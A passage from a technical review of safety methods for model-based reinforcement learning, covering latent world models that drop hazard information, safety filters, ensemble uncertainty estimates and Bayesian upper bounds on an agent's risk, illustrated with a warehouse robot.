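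Value-equivalent models need to predict only what matters for reward. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates, which compute a state's value from the next reward and the value of the states that follow. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that such a model can be sufficient for optimal planning while ignoring many aspects of the environment, and connects this result to MuZero's loss. Because the planning is optimal only with respect to the reward, the model may still leave out people who don't affect it. A designer can retain some of this missing information by making the model predict the value of the safety cost as well.

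Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, also train without a decoder. Their loss is

$$\sum_t\lambda^t\Big(\big\|z'_t-\mathrm{sg}(e_\theta(o_{t+1}))\big\|^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\Big).$$

The first term compares the predicted next latent state $z'_t$ with the encoding of the next observation. The other two are cross-entropies for the reward and for the estimated sum of future rewards $q_t$, and $\lambda$ gives later steps less weight. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. Their agent outperformed earlier methods, including Dreamer, across 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. This is good evidence that leaving out detail can help an agent earn reward, but the tasks had no separate measure of safety. *On the role of planning in model-based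 deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero made its model more faithful without fundamentally changing what planning contributed.

Joint-embedding models predict the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder that mapped every image to the same point would make this trivial, so the loss includes a term that keeps latent states spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in some linear systems, both terms of the loss can still reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. The proof constructs an encoder that keeps only the stable variables. The unstable variables do not affect these, so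 the model predicts them without error, and rescaling them gives the required spread. A controller that relies on this latent state cannot stabilise the system.

The remedy adds a loss for reconstructing the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them. If the training actions are varied enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder cannot discard any direction that the actions can reach within the horizon. This guarantee covers the robot's own tilt, but it covers a packer only where the robot's actions affect the packer's movements.

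Object-based models represent a scene as a list of objects and predict how each will move and interact. This suits collision prediction because a person has an entry in the list even if they cover only a few pixels. But the model can miss hazards it doesn't recognise as objects, such as a wet floor, and it can merge a person with something else, such as a packer with the crate they are carrying.

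### One latent state for a safe and an unsafe situation

Suppose the encoder maps an empty aisle and an aisle with a kneeling packer to the same latent state. A packer is present in 1 of 50 such cases, and driving on would then cause a collision. The best possible hazard predictor gives both aisles a risk of 2 percent. Under a 1 percent limit, the robot refuses to enter 49 empty aisles for every occupied one. If a packer is present in only 1 of 200 cases, the predicted risk is 0.5 percent and the robot drives into every kneeling packer. Both predictions match the observed frequencies. Making the hazard predictor larger or training it longer would not help, because it receives the same input for both aisles.

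Monitoring the world model for prediction errors may not help either, as Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$. If the agent does nothing, $x_1$ stays at 0 while $x_2$ grows exponentially from any positive starting value. The system is safe as long as

$$h=1-x_1-\ell x_2\ge 0,\qquad \ell>0.$$

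If $x_2$ starts at 0, $h$ stays at 1 forever, but if it starts at 0.01, $h$ eventually falls below zero and keeps falling. Both histories have the same latent states and actions throughout, and the latent model predicts both perfectly. Any monitor that relies only on latent states and actions therefore gives the same result for the safe history and the unsafe one. A similar problem would arise if a robot's battery were overheating while its encoder recorded only position.

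Some omissions do less harm. If the hidden variable shrinks by itself, the error in the latent safety estimate is bounded, and the designer can add that bound as a margin. If the hidden variable affects $x_1$, a monitor can infer it from how the latent state moves. Mootz and colleagues also tested learned encoders for cartpole. The variation in true safety among states with the same latent state indicated which encoders had a useful safety bound, but the model's prediction error did not.

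### Experiments with hot wax and hidden rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, produced this failure on a real robot arm. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the observations don't show whether the situation is currently unsafe, from a prediction gap, where a failure is visible once it happens but not beforehand.

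To study the estimation gap, they had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the rule that the wax must not exceed 72°C. A colour camera shows temperature only indirectly, through melting, while an infrared camera measures it. They trained Dreamer world models on 180 remotely operated lifts and built a safety filter on each. By default, the arm left the pan in place, so the filter had to lift it in time. With both cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the colour camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85 percent of trials.

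Kim and colleagues also offer a test that engineers can run before deployment. They train a linear classifier to predict the safety label $Y$ from the encoder's output for an observation $X$ and estimate the share of the uncertainty about the label that the observation removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{cross-entropy of the classifier}}{H(Y)}.$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain the label is before seeing the observation. In the wax task, the estimate was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared ones. Plain accuracy showed a much smaller gap, at 87 and 97 percent, because most moments were safe. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe moments showed a larger one, at 63 and 98 percent. These figures come from a small test set, a tenth of 40 trajectories.

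The remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The model receives colour images but learns to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without infrared input. The information test gave 0.15, no better than before, because the colour images had not changed. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the extra target how actions affect danger, in this case that lifting the pan reduces the risk of overheating. The filter's timing was still imprecise. On an infrared brightness scale where failure begins at 0.75, it intervened at 0.52 on average (standard deviation 0.21), compared with 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07) for the filter with both cameras.

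For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill but not whether a closed bottle is full, which a touch sensor on the gripper can partly indicate. With the camera alone, the world model gave a failure probability below 20 percent to more than half of the movements that spilled rice. With touch added, it gave a probability that low to only one such movement.

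No change to the encoder can recover what the camera never recorded, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for stopping the arm. They used conformal prediction to choose a failure probability above which the arm would stop, aiming to let through at most 12 percent of spills. The thresholds were 2 percent for the camera model and 24 percent for the model with touch. Both systems then spilled rice in 14 percent of 50 trials with a full bottle, but the missing information made the camera system far more cautious. With an empty bottle, it allowed only 18 percent of the harmless pours, while the system with touch allowed 60 percent.

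The tasks were simple, and the researchers knew in advance which quantity was hidden and which sensor would reveal it. Those two facts may be the hardest things to find out in a warehouse.

### How much caution a latent state forces

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turn this cost into a number that engineers can compute from a labelled log. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If cell $j$ holds $g_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ unsafe ones, the overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action:

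$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}g_j}{\sum_j g_j}.$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action in the log must refuse every action in any cell with $b_j\ge1$, including the safe ones. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. A filter that uses the exact latent state can make finer distinctions, so the overlap is not a strict limit for real filters. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells.

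They used the measure to compare three places where safety labels can enter training. The test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with one block in a random position. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and speed. Each action was a group of five pushes, and before each one the filter either let it through or braked. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. By this definition, 16.8 percent of the logged actions were unsafe. All three filters had conformal thresholds meant to accept at most 2 percent of unsafe actions.

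| Measure | Classifier on a frozen world model | Labels in the world model's loss | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted where the block was the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes that ended at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
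| Episodes that ended at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of episodes ended at a wall and 11 percent at the block. The filter on the frozen model accepted 15.3 percent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. It still met its overall target because position and speed were enough to detect most wall contacts.

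A further test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the frozen model did not judge both scenes correctly in any pair. The filter with labels in the loss did so in 10 percent of pairs, and the filter with the separate encoder in 86 percent. The frozen model was a joint-embedding model trained with the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues. That loss preserves information about what actions can change, so it did not protect the position of the block, which the ball could not move.

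The separate encoder's advantage may not come only from where the labels entered, because it also had a different architecture, a latent state of 20 numbers instead of 192, and an additional target, the braking time. The small classifier that tested the latent states also refused 25.9 percent of safe actions when it received the simulator's full state, including the block's position. The separate encoder therefore seems to have both preserved the information and arranged it in a form that a small classifier could use. Mootz and colleagues limit their claims to one environment and one world model.

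### Choosing where the labels enter

A classifier on a frozen model takes the least training, and handling a new kind of harm only requires retraining one small network. *AnySafe* (2025) even lets a user specify what to avoid at run time by supplying an image of it. But the labels don't influence the latent state. The same is true when the predictor trains alongside the model behind a stop-gradient, as the reward predictor does during the pretraining phase in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026). A classifier on a frozen model makes sense after a test such as those of Kim or Mootz and their colleagues has found the relevant information in the latent state.

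Labels in the world model's own loss can shape the latent state that the planner uses in its rollouts. A hazard predictor can then estimate danger many steps ahead, as SafeDreamer's cost predictor does. But a rare label competes with the other terms in the loss. In the maze, the label had a weight of one and changed little. A larger weight might have preserved the block, but it would have distorted the probabilities and possibly made the model worse for planning. Changing the definition of harm also requires retraining the world model.

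A separate encoder performed best in the only direct comparison of the three, and it cannot damage the planner's model. But it learns from labels alone, so it needs enough examples of harm, and a log with 1 harmful step in 1,000 has far fewer than the maze did. The encoder also takes real observations as input, and in the maze it evaluated one action at a time. To evaluate step 15 of a 20-step route, it would need either a model of how its own latent state changes or predicted images from the world model, and those images may no longer show the packer.

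## Measuring what the model does not know

A hazard predictor returns a single number, and a risk of 0.5 percent looks the same whether it is based on thousands of logged trips or none. If a forklift enters the aisle, the network returns a probability even if the log contains no forklifts. The planner also needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to know how far to trust that probability.

### Training several models and comparing them

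The usual method is to train a group of models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used an ensemble in PETS, a planning agent introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS learned a simulated running task from an eighth of the data that a leading method without a world model needed.

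Each member of the ensemble is a probabilistic network. Given a state and an action, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the next state $s'$. For a single number such as a packer's position, training minimises

$$\frac{(\mu-s')^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma^2.$$

The first term penalises errors, but less when the predicted variance is large, and the second penalises large variances. If packers sometimes step back and sometimes don't, the network learns a wide distribution, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. But Chua and colleagues warn that the variance can take arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs, so a single network's variance does not measure the uncertainty that comes from limited training data.

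Engineers build the ensemble by starting several networks from different random weights and training each on its own sample of the log, drawn at random with replacement and as large as the log itself. Each sample therefore repeats some records and omits about 37 percent of the log. Training pulls all members towards the same answer on cases that resemble many in the log, but they extrapolate in different ways to cases unlike any in it, so their predictions spread out. Chua and colleagues found that five members were enough for all their experiments.

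To predict further ahead, PETS makes many copies of the current state and advances each one by sampling from an ensemble member's predictions. In one variant, each copy stays with the same member for the whole rollout. Differences between members then build up, and the planner can separate them from the random variation within each member's predictions.

### Dividing the variance of a yes-or-no event

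The same procedure works for hazard predictors. Suppose $B$ members give the harmful event probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_B$ with mean $\bar p$. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $\bar p$ is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the law of total variance to divide it into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

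The first part is the average variance that the members themselves predict, and the second is the variance between members. Two ensembles with the same mean can divide very differently:

| Members' predictions | Mean | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.090 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

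Under the warehouse's 1 percent limit, the robot should not take the route in either case, but its next step depends on whether the members agree. If all five predict 10 percent, more data of the same kind would probably not change the estimate, so the planner should look for a less dangerous action, such as the long route or a lower speed. If four predict 1 or 2 percent and the fifth predicts 45, the route may be nearly safe or extremely dangerous. To find out which, the robot can stop at a distance, look from another angle or ask an operator, and engineers can collect more examples of the situation. Until this is resolved, the robot should stay off the route, whether the planner uses the mean or, more cautiously, the most pessimistic plausible model.

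Both ensembles predict an average of one collision in ten trips, but they differ on the chance of at least one. If the true risk is 10 percent per trip, that chance is 65 percent. Weighting the divided ensemble's members equally gives 29 percent. If the fifth member is right, however, the robot will average four or five collisions in ten trips.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model and its inputs. For example, if the encoder gives an empty aisle and one with a kneeling packer the same latent state, all ensemble members learn to predict the same risk for both. The epistemic variance is then close to zero, even though a second camera could remove the uncertainty.

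### Other measures and their costs

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to train as one model, and about five times as much storage. Engineers can train the members in parallel, which saves time but, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes, does not reduce total computation. Several other methods avoid some of this extra computation and storage.

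| Method | How it measures uncertainty | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | Learns a normal distribution for each weight and predicts with several random draws | Twice as many parameters, and several passes per prediction |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws whole sets of weights in proportion to how well they fit the data and prior assumptions | Very heavy computation, and sensitivity to settings |
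| Dropout | Switches off random units in one network and repeats the prediction | Many passes per prediction |
| Density score | Measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training data | One pass, but no estimate of how the outcome might differ |
| Recent prediction error | Compares the last few forecasts with what happened | Almost free, but available only after the robot has acted |

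Gillis and Trappenberg regard full ensembles as the gold standard, though they rate some density methods among the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Density methods suit run-time filters that treat unfamiliar latent states as unsafe. Another approach trains one network to output both kinds of uncertainty directly. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds this approach to TD-MPC2 and gives the planner separate penalties for predicted safety cost and model uncertainty.

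Recent prediction error helps detect gradual changes, such as worn brakes, but a large error may also be due to chance. The robot cannot use past errors to compare two routes it has not yet tried, and these errors may not reveal dangers that the encoder discards, as in the two-variable system of Mootz and colleagues.

### Why the members can be wrong together

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals what the model does not know only if the members make different mistakes. If a broken contact switch kept some collisions out of the warehouse log, training each member on a different sample of the log does not help, because no sample contains those collisions.

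Ensemble members trained in similar ways can also make similar predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members with independent starting weights converged to very similar predictions, which stayed similar on shifted data even though their errors grew. Graph networks smooth information between neighbouring points, which limits how much the members' predictions differ, so the problem may be milder in other networks.

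Some ensembles save computation by sharing layers between members, which makes their errors more alike. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared a published robot world model of this kind with an ensemble of independently trained models. Training the models independently roughly halved overconfidence at a horizon of 100 steps, but the true value still fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 15 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a calibrated normal distribution.

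How well disagreement indicates prediction error also depends on how the actions are chosen. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test of five latent world models. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.03 when they were random. A planner that searches for new routes may therefore try actions for which disagreement is not a useful warning.

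In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a further problem with long rollouts in recurrent state-space models like Dreamer's, using four simulated control tasks. They trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the networks disagreed over 50 imagined steps. They then ran the same actions in the simulator to find the true error.

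From familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low while the error grew. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but soon fell to the familiar level, although the error kept growing. The rollouts also overestimated reward. Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards latent states common in training, where the members agree. Because they chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, part of the fall may be regression to the mean. That would not explain why disagreement also stayed low from familiar states as the error grew.

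In the warehouse, a rollout that begins with a forklift might become a rollout of an ordinary aisle within a few steps. The hazard predictors would then all predict low risk, but for the wrong scene. A planner should therefore give more weight to disagreement in the first few steps than to agreement near the horizon.

### Planning with the two uncertainties separated

PETS estimates both kinds of uncertainty but ranks plans only by their average reward. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built a planner called RAZER that treats the two differently. It scores each action sequence by

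$$C=\bar c+w_A\sum_t\sqrt{V^A_t}-w_E\sum_t\sqrt{V^E_t}+w_S\sum_t\mathbf 1[P_t>\delta].$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average task cost over the rollouts, and the weights $w$ are positive or zero. $V^A_t$ is the average variance that the members predict at step $t$, and $V^E_t$ is the variance between their predictions. $P_t$ is the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region, and the last term adds a large penalty at every step where $P_t$ exceeds the limit $\delta$. The planner therefore avoids states with random outcomes but seeks out unfamiliar ones, because visiting them produces data that the model lacks. If it treated the two variances as one quantity, it could keep returning to a noisy state with nothing left to learn.

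In one test, an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges, the shortest of which was exposed to random gusts of wind. Planning by average cost succeeded in 58 percent of 50 runs. With the same learned model, a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty raised success to up to 96 percent, though a very large penalty slowed the agent. Wind was the main danger on the shortest bridge, so penalising randomness also penalised danger. Two of the other three tests used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned models, so they tested the planner but not the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

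The bonus for ignorance is suitable for a simulator or an empty building, but not for a warehouse with people in it. When an agent has to learn from a fixed log and cannot collect more data, designers usually reverse the sign. The method introduced in *MOPO* (2020) replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains, is to make performance inside the model a lower bound on performance in reality. Otherwise the policy may exploit states where the model wrongly predicts a high reward.

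*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the original method sets $u$ to the largest aleatoric uncertainty that any member predicts, though textbooks often describe $u$ as disagreement between members. In MOPO's experiments, penalties based on predicted variance and on disagreement did about equally well on standard tasks. The variance penalty did better on out-of-distribution tasks, and both beat no penalty.

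Recent work also supports such penalties. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the rewards a walking robot's policy earned in the model and in simulation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes a less pessimistic approach, optimising average performance over the ensemble without a penalty. None of these experiments measured harm.

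### An experiment in which the penalty did not reduce collisions

In *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhaohui Wang (2026) tested directly how an uncertainty penalty affects collisions. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances with 32 laser beams, and each run ended when it reached the goal, hit something or ran out of time. The planner ranked 50 ten-step action sequences by the predicted distance to the goal, a small penalty for effort and a risk term with weight $\lambda$.

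Wang kept the world model and planner fixed and varied the risk term. The first version was disagreement about the robot's next state, and the others used information about obstacles or past collisions:

| Risk term | Collisions, $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
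| Time until an obstacle is within 40 cm | 26% | 12% | 11% | – |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The AUC is the probability that a signal is higher in a randomly chosen collision case than in a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Each collision rate comes from 200 runs, with the same starting positions and obstacles for every risk term. Estimating uncertainty also took more computing time than predicting collisions. A run took 1.0 seconds without a risk term, 1.1 with the collision predictor, 1.4 with a three-member ensemble and 4.2 with dropout.

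According to Wang, the model was most uncertain in open areas with little data. Moving obstacles were easy to predict once the robot had observed them, so uncertainty near them was low. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into predictable but narrow gaps. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06. Uncertainty was thus almost unrelated to danger, which is a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that it was "anti-correlated with safety".

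The evidence that the penalty made things worse is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The collision rate rose from 26 to 34 percent, or from 52 collisions to 68. Wang doesn't test this rise for significance, and the only test reported for these results compares the penalty, at 34 percent, with the learned predictor, at 14 percent. If the runs are treated as independent, a 95 percent interval for the rise goes from about −1 to 17 percentage points, though an analysis of the matched runs might narrow it. The data are good evidence that the penalty gave no large benefit, but only suggestive evidence that it did harm. Wang also doesn't say which world model produced this table, and the 26 percent baseline matches none of the rates given for the paper's four models, which range from 12 to 38 percent.

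The comparison favours the signals based on obstacles. Distance to an obstacle almost defines a collision, so its perfect AUC is unsurprising, and few harms in a warehouse or a computer system can be measured so directly. The learned predictor is the more relevant alternative, but it is unclear how it could reach an AUC of 0.97 without the obstacles' positions. According to the appendix, its only inputs are the robot's position, velocity and action, and the obstacles are in new random places in every run. Until someone reproduces that result, the results for the distance measures are more reliable.

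More importantly, with $\lambda=0$ the planner's cost contained no term for collisions, so only uncertainty could steer it away from obstacles. The experiment therefore tested uncertainty as a substitute for a hazard estimate, and it failed. The experiment did not test a planner that uses uncertainty to decide when to distrust its hazard estimate. It also did not measure disagreement about the probability of harm, as in the example with 0.01 and 0.45. Members can disagree about exactly where a robot will be in an empty hall and still all correctly predict that it will hit nobody.

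Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent cannot see everything and the cost changes abruptly, as at a collision, and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in smooth, fully observed tasks. But the difference between unfamiliar and dangerous matters in other settings too. The packing tables are still dangerous after the robot has passed them thousands of times, and a newly painted empty aisle is safe even though it looks unfamiliar. A penalty on unfamiliarity would send the robot past the tables instead of down the aisle. A hazard predictor that doesn't measure unfamiliarity would handle both places well, but it might assign a risk of 0.1 percent to the first forklift the robot meets.

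Wang recommends checking any risk signal against labelled outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if its AUC is below 0.65. This test is sensible for a signal that has to predict harm, but less suitable for one that has to detect situations missing from the training data, because a held-out part of the warehouse log contains no forklifts either. To test the second kind of signal, engineers could remove one known hazard from the training data, such as every trip with a ladder in the aisle, and check whether disagreement rises on the removed trips.

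## Bounding the risk when several models fit the data

When the models in an ensemble disagree about a risk, the ensemble can't show which one is right, but a planner can use either the mean prediction or the most pessimistic plausible one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove conditions under which the pessimistic prediction is an upper bound on the true risk. Their proofs require an exact probability for every theory under consideration, which an ensemble only roughly approximates.

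When one of several models is correct but we don't know which, averaging their risk predictions can let a mistaken majority outweigh the correct model. Acting on the highest prediction avoids this, because it is never lower than the correct one, but a single badly wrong model could then block every action. The proofs therefore use the data to decide which models can safely be ignored.

### What the proofs assume

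The argument starts from a countable set of theories, meaning that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Each theory is a complete world model that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. One of them, with index $i^*$, is true in the sense that it generated the data $D$.

Each theory has a prior $P(i)$, its probability before any data arrive. The true theory's prior has to be above zero, because no amount of data can raise a theory from zero. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each theory after the data:

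$$w_i=P(i\mid D)=\frac{P(i)\,P_i(D)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(D)}.$$

A theory gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than the theories did on average.

Harm is a yes-or-no event $H$, and each theory $i$ predicts its probability $h_i$ for a proposed action in the current situation. The aim is to find an upper bound on $h_{i^*}$, the risk under the true theory, without knowing which theory is true. A guardrail, here a safety filter that can only reject actions, can then reject any action whose bound exceeds a limit.

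### The bound for independent data

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories make identical predictions, the posterior probability of the true theory converges to 1. With each observation, the log ratio of its posterior to a rival's grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two theories, which is positive because their predictions differ. For infinitely many theories, Bengio and colleagues rely on a 1949 theorem by J. L. Doob.

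After some number of observations $N$, the true theory therefore has the highest posterior and keeps it. The guardrail picks the theory $m$ with the largest product $w_ih_i$, which is a theory that is both plausible and alarming. From $N$ onwards,

$$h_{i^*}\le h_m.$$

The proof takes one line: $w_{i^*}h_m\ge w_mh_m\ge w_{i^*}h_{i^*}$. The first inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the second because $m$ has the largest product. Dividing by $w_{i^*}$ gives the bound. The theorem doesn't give a value for $N$, so an operator can't tell whether the log is already long enough.

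### Two bounds for data that are not independent

An agent's data are rarely independent. For example, a robot's past observations influence its routes, and its routes determine what it observes next. When data are dependent, the true theory may never receive the most weight. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a 10 percent chance, a rival gives it 100 percent, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory loses weight to the rival, and no later data can restore it.

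Bengio and colleagues show that bad luck of this kind has a limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. To prove it, they follow the inverse of that posterior, $W=1/w_{i^*}$. When an observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $W$ by $\bar P(z)/P_{i^*}(z)$, where $\bar P$ is the posterior-weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Since the true theory generates $z$, the expected value of this factor is

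$$\sum_z P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P_{i^*}(z)}\le 1,$$

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true theory. $W$ therefore does not grow on average. Ville's inequality states that such a quantity, if it is never negative, has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to a share price. If the price had more than a 10 percent chance of growing tenfold at some point, investors could make an expected profit by waiting to sell until it did.

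The weaker of the two bounds follows directly. The true theory's product $w_{i^*}h_{i^*}$ can't exceed the largest product, and its posterior is at least $\delta P(i^*)$, so

$$h_{i^*}\le\frac{\max_i w_ih_i}{\delta P(i^*)}.$$

The stronger bound uses a credible set, a short list of theories that the data have not made too improbable. The guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps the theory at rank $n$ if

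$$w_n\ge\alpha\,(w_1+\dots+w_n).$$

The bound is the highest $h_i$ in this set, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$. The sum in brackets never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$. With the same probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\alpha$, so the set always includes it. This guarantee covers all steps and actions together, but the risk that the guardrail permits on each action still accumulates.

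### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse robot has to carry a crate down a ramp. The harmful event is that the crate falls off, and the warehouse accepts a risk of at most 10 percent. Three theories about the ramp started with equal priors of one third, and the log has since changed their weights:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the crate falls | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp is dry | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
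| The ramp is worn | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| The ramp is oily | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, 0.077, so a guardrail that uses the average lets the robot proceed, even though the crate will probably fall if the ramp is oily.

The credible set always contains the dry theory. It contains the worn theory if $\alpha$ is at most 0.26 (0.25 divided by 0.95) and the oily theory if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05. With $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is 0.10 and the robot may proceed. With $\alpha=0.03$, the bound is 0.90 and the robot may not proceed.

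The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how often the operator can tolerate a wrong bound. A failure probability of 0.1 requires $\alpha$ below 0.1/3, or about 0.033, so the guaranteed bound is 0.90. To get the smaller bound of 0.10, the operator must accept a failure probability above 0.15, because the set must exclude the oily theory. At a failure probability of 0.1, the weaker bound gives 0.045/0.033, or 1.35, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The rule for independent data also selects the oily theory and returns 0.90.

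To meet the guarantee, the robot must therefore stop because of a theory that is 95 percent likely to be false. That may be reasonable if a person is standing at the foot of the ramp, but a robot that treated every ramp this way would make very few deliveries.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. This one had 10 arms and lasted up to 25 steps. Each arm had ten known features with values of 0 or 1, and a hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of those features for which it had a value of 1, and individual rewards varied randomly around that average.

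If a payout exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most attractive arms were also the most dangerous. Each of the hidden list's 1,024 possible values served as a theory, and the computer could calculate the theories' posteriors exactly. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

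The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the permitted risk:

| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| True theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no explosions with low limits, but many with a limit of 10 percent |
| Posterior average | No explosions with low limits, frequent ones with higher limits, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
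| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the credible set with $\alpha$ near 0 |
| Credible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, even with higher limits |
| Credible set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse |
| Credible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent |

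The ramp suggests why an intermediate $\alpha$ did no better than the average. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.26, only the dry theory remains in the credible set and the estimate falls to 0.01, below the average of 0.077. The average gives some weight to an unlikely theory that predicts high risk, whereas the credible set either counts that theory in full or drops it.

The theorem also gave no guarantee at the values of $\alpha$ that let the agent play. With 1,024 equally likely lists, each has a prior of about 0.001, so limiting the failure probability to 10 percent requires $\alpha$ below 0.0001. Above 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test with random actions, large values of $\alpha$ still gave estimates above the true risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimates were usually too low. The overall rate was good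 because of the less dangerous actions, where overestimating the risk matters least.

### When none of the theories is true

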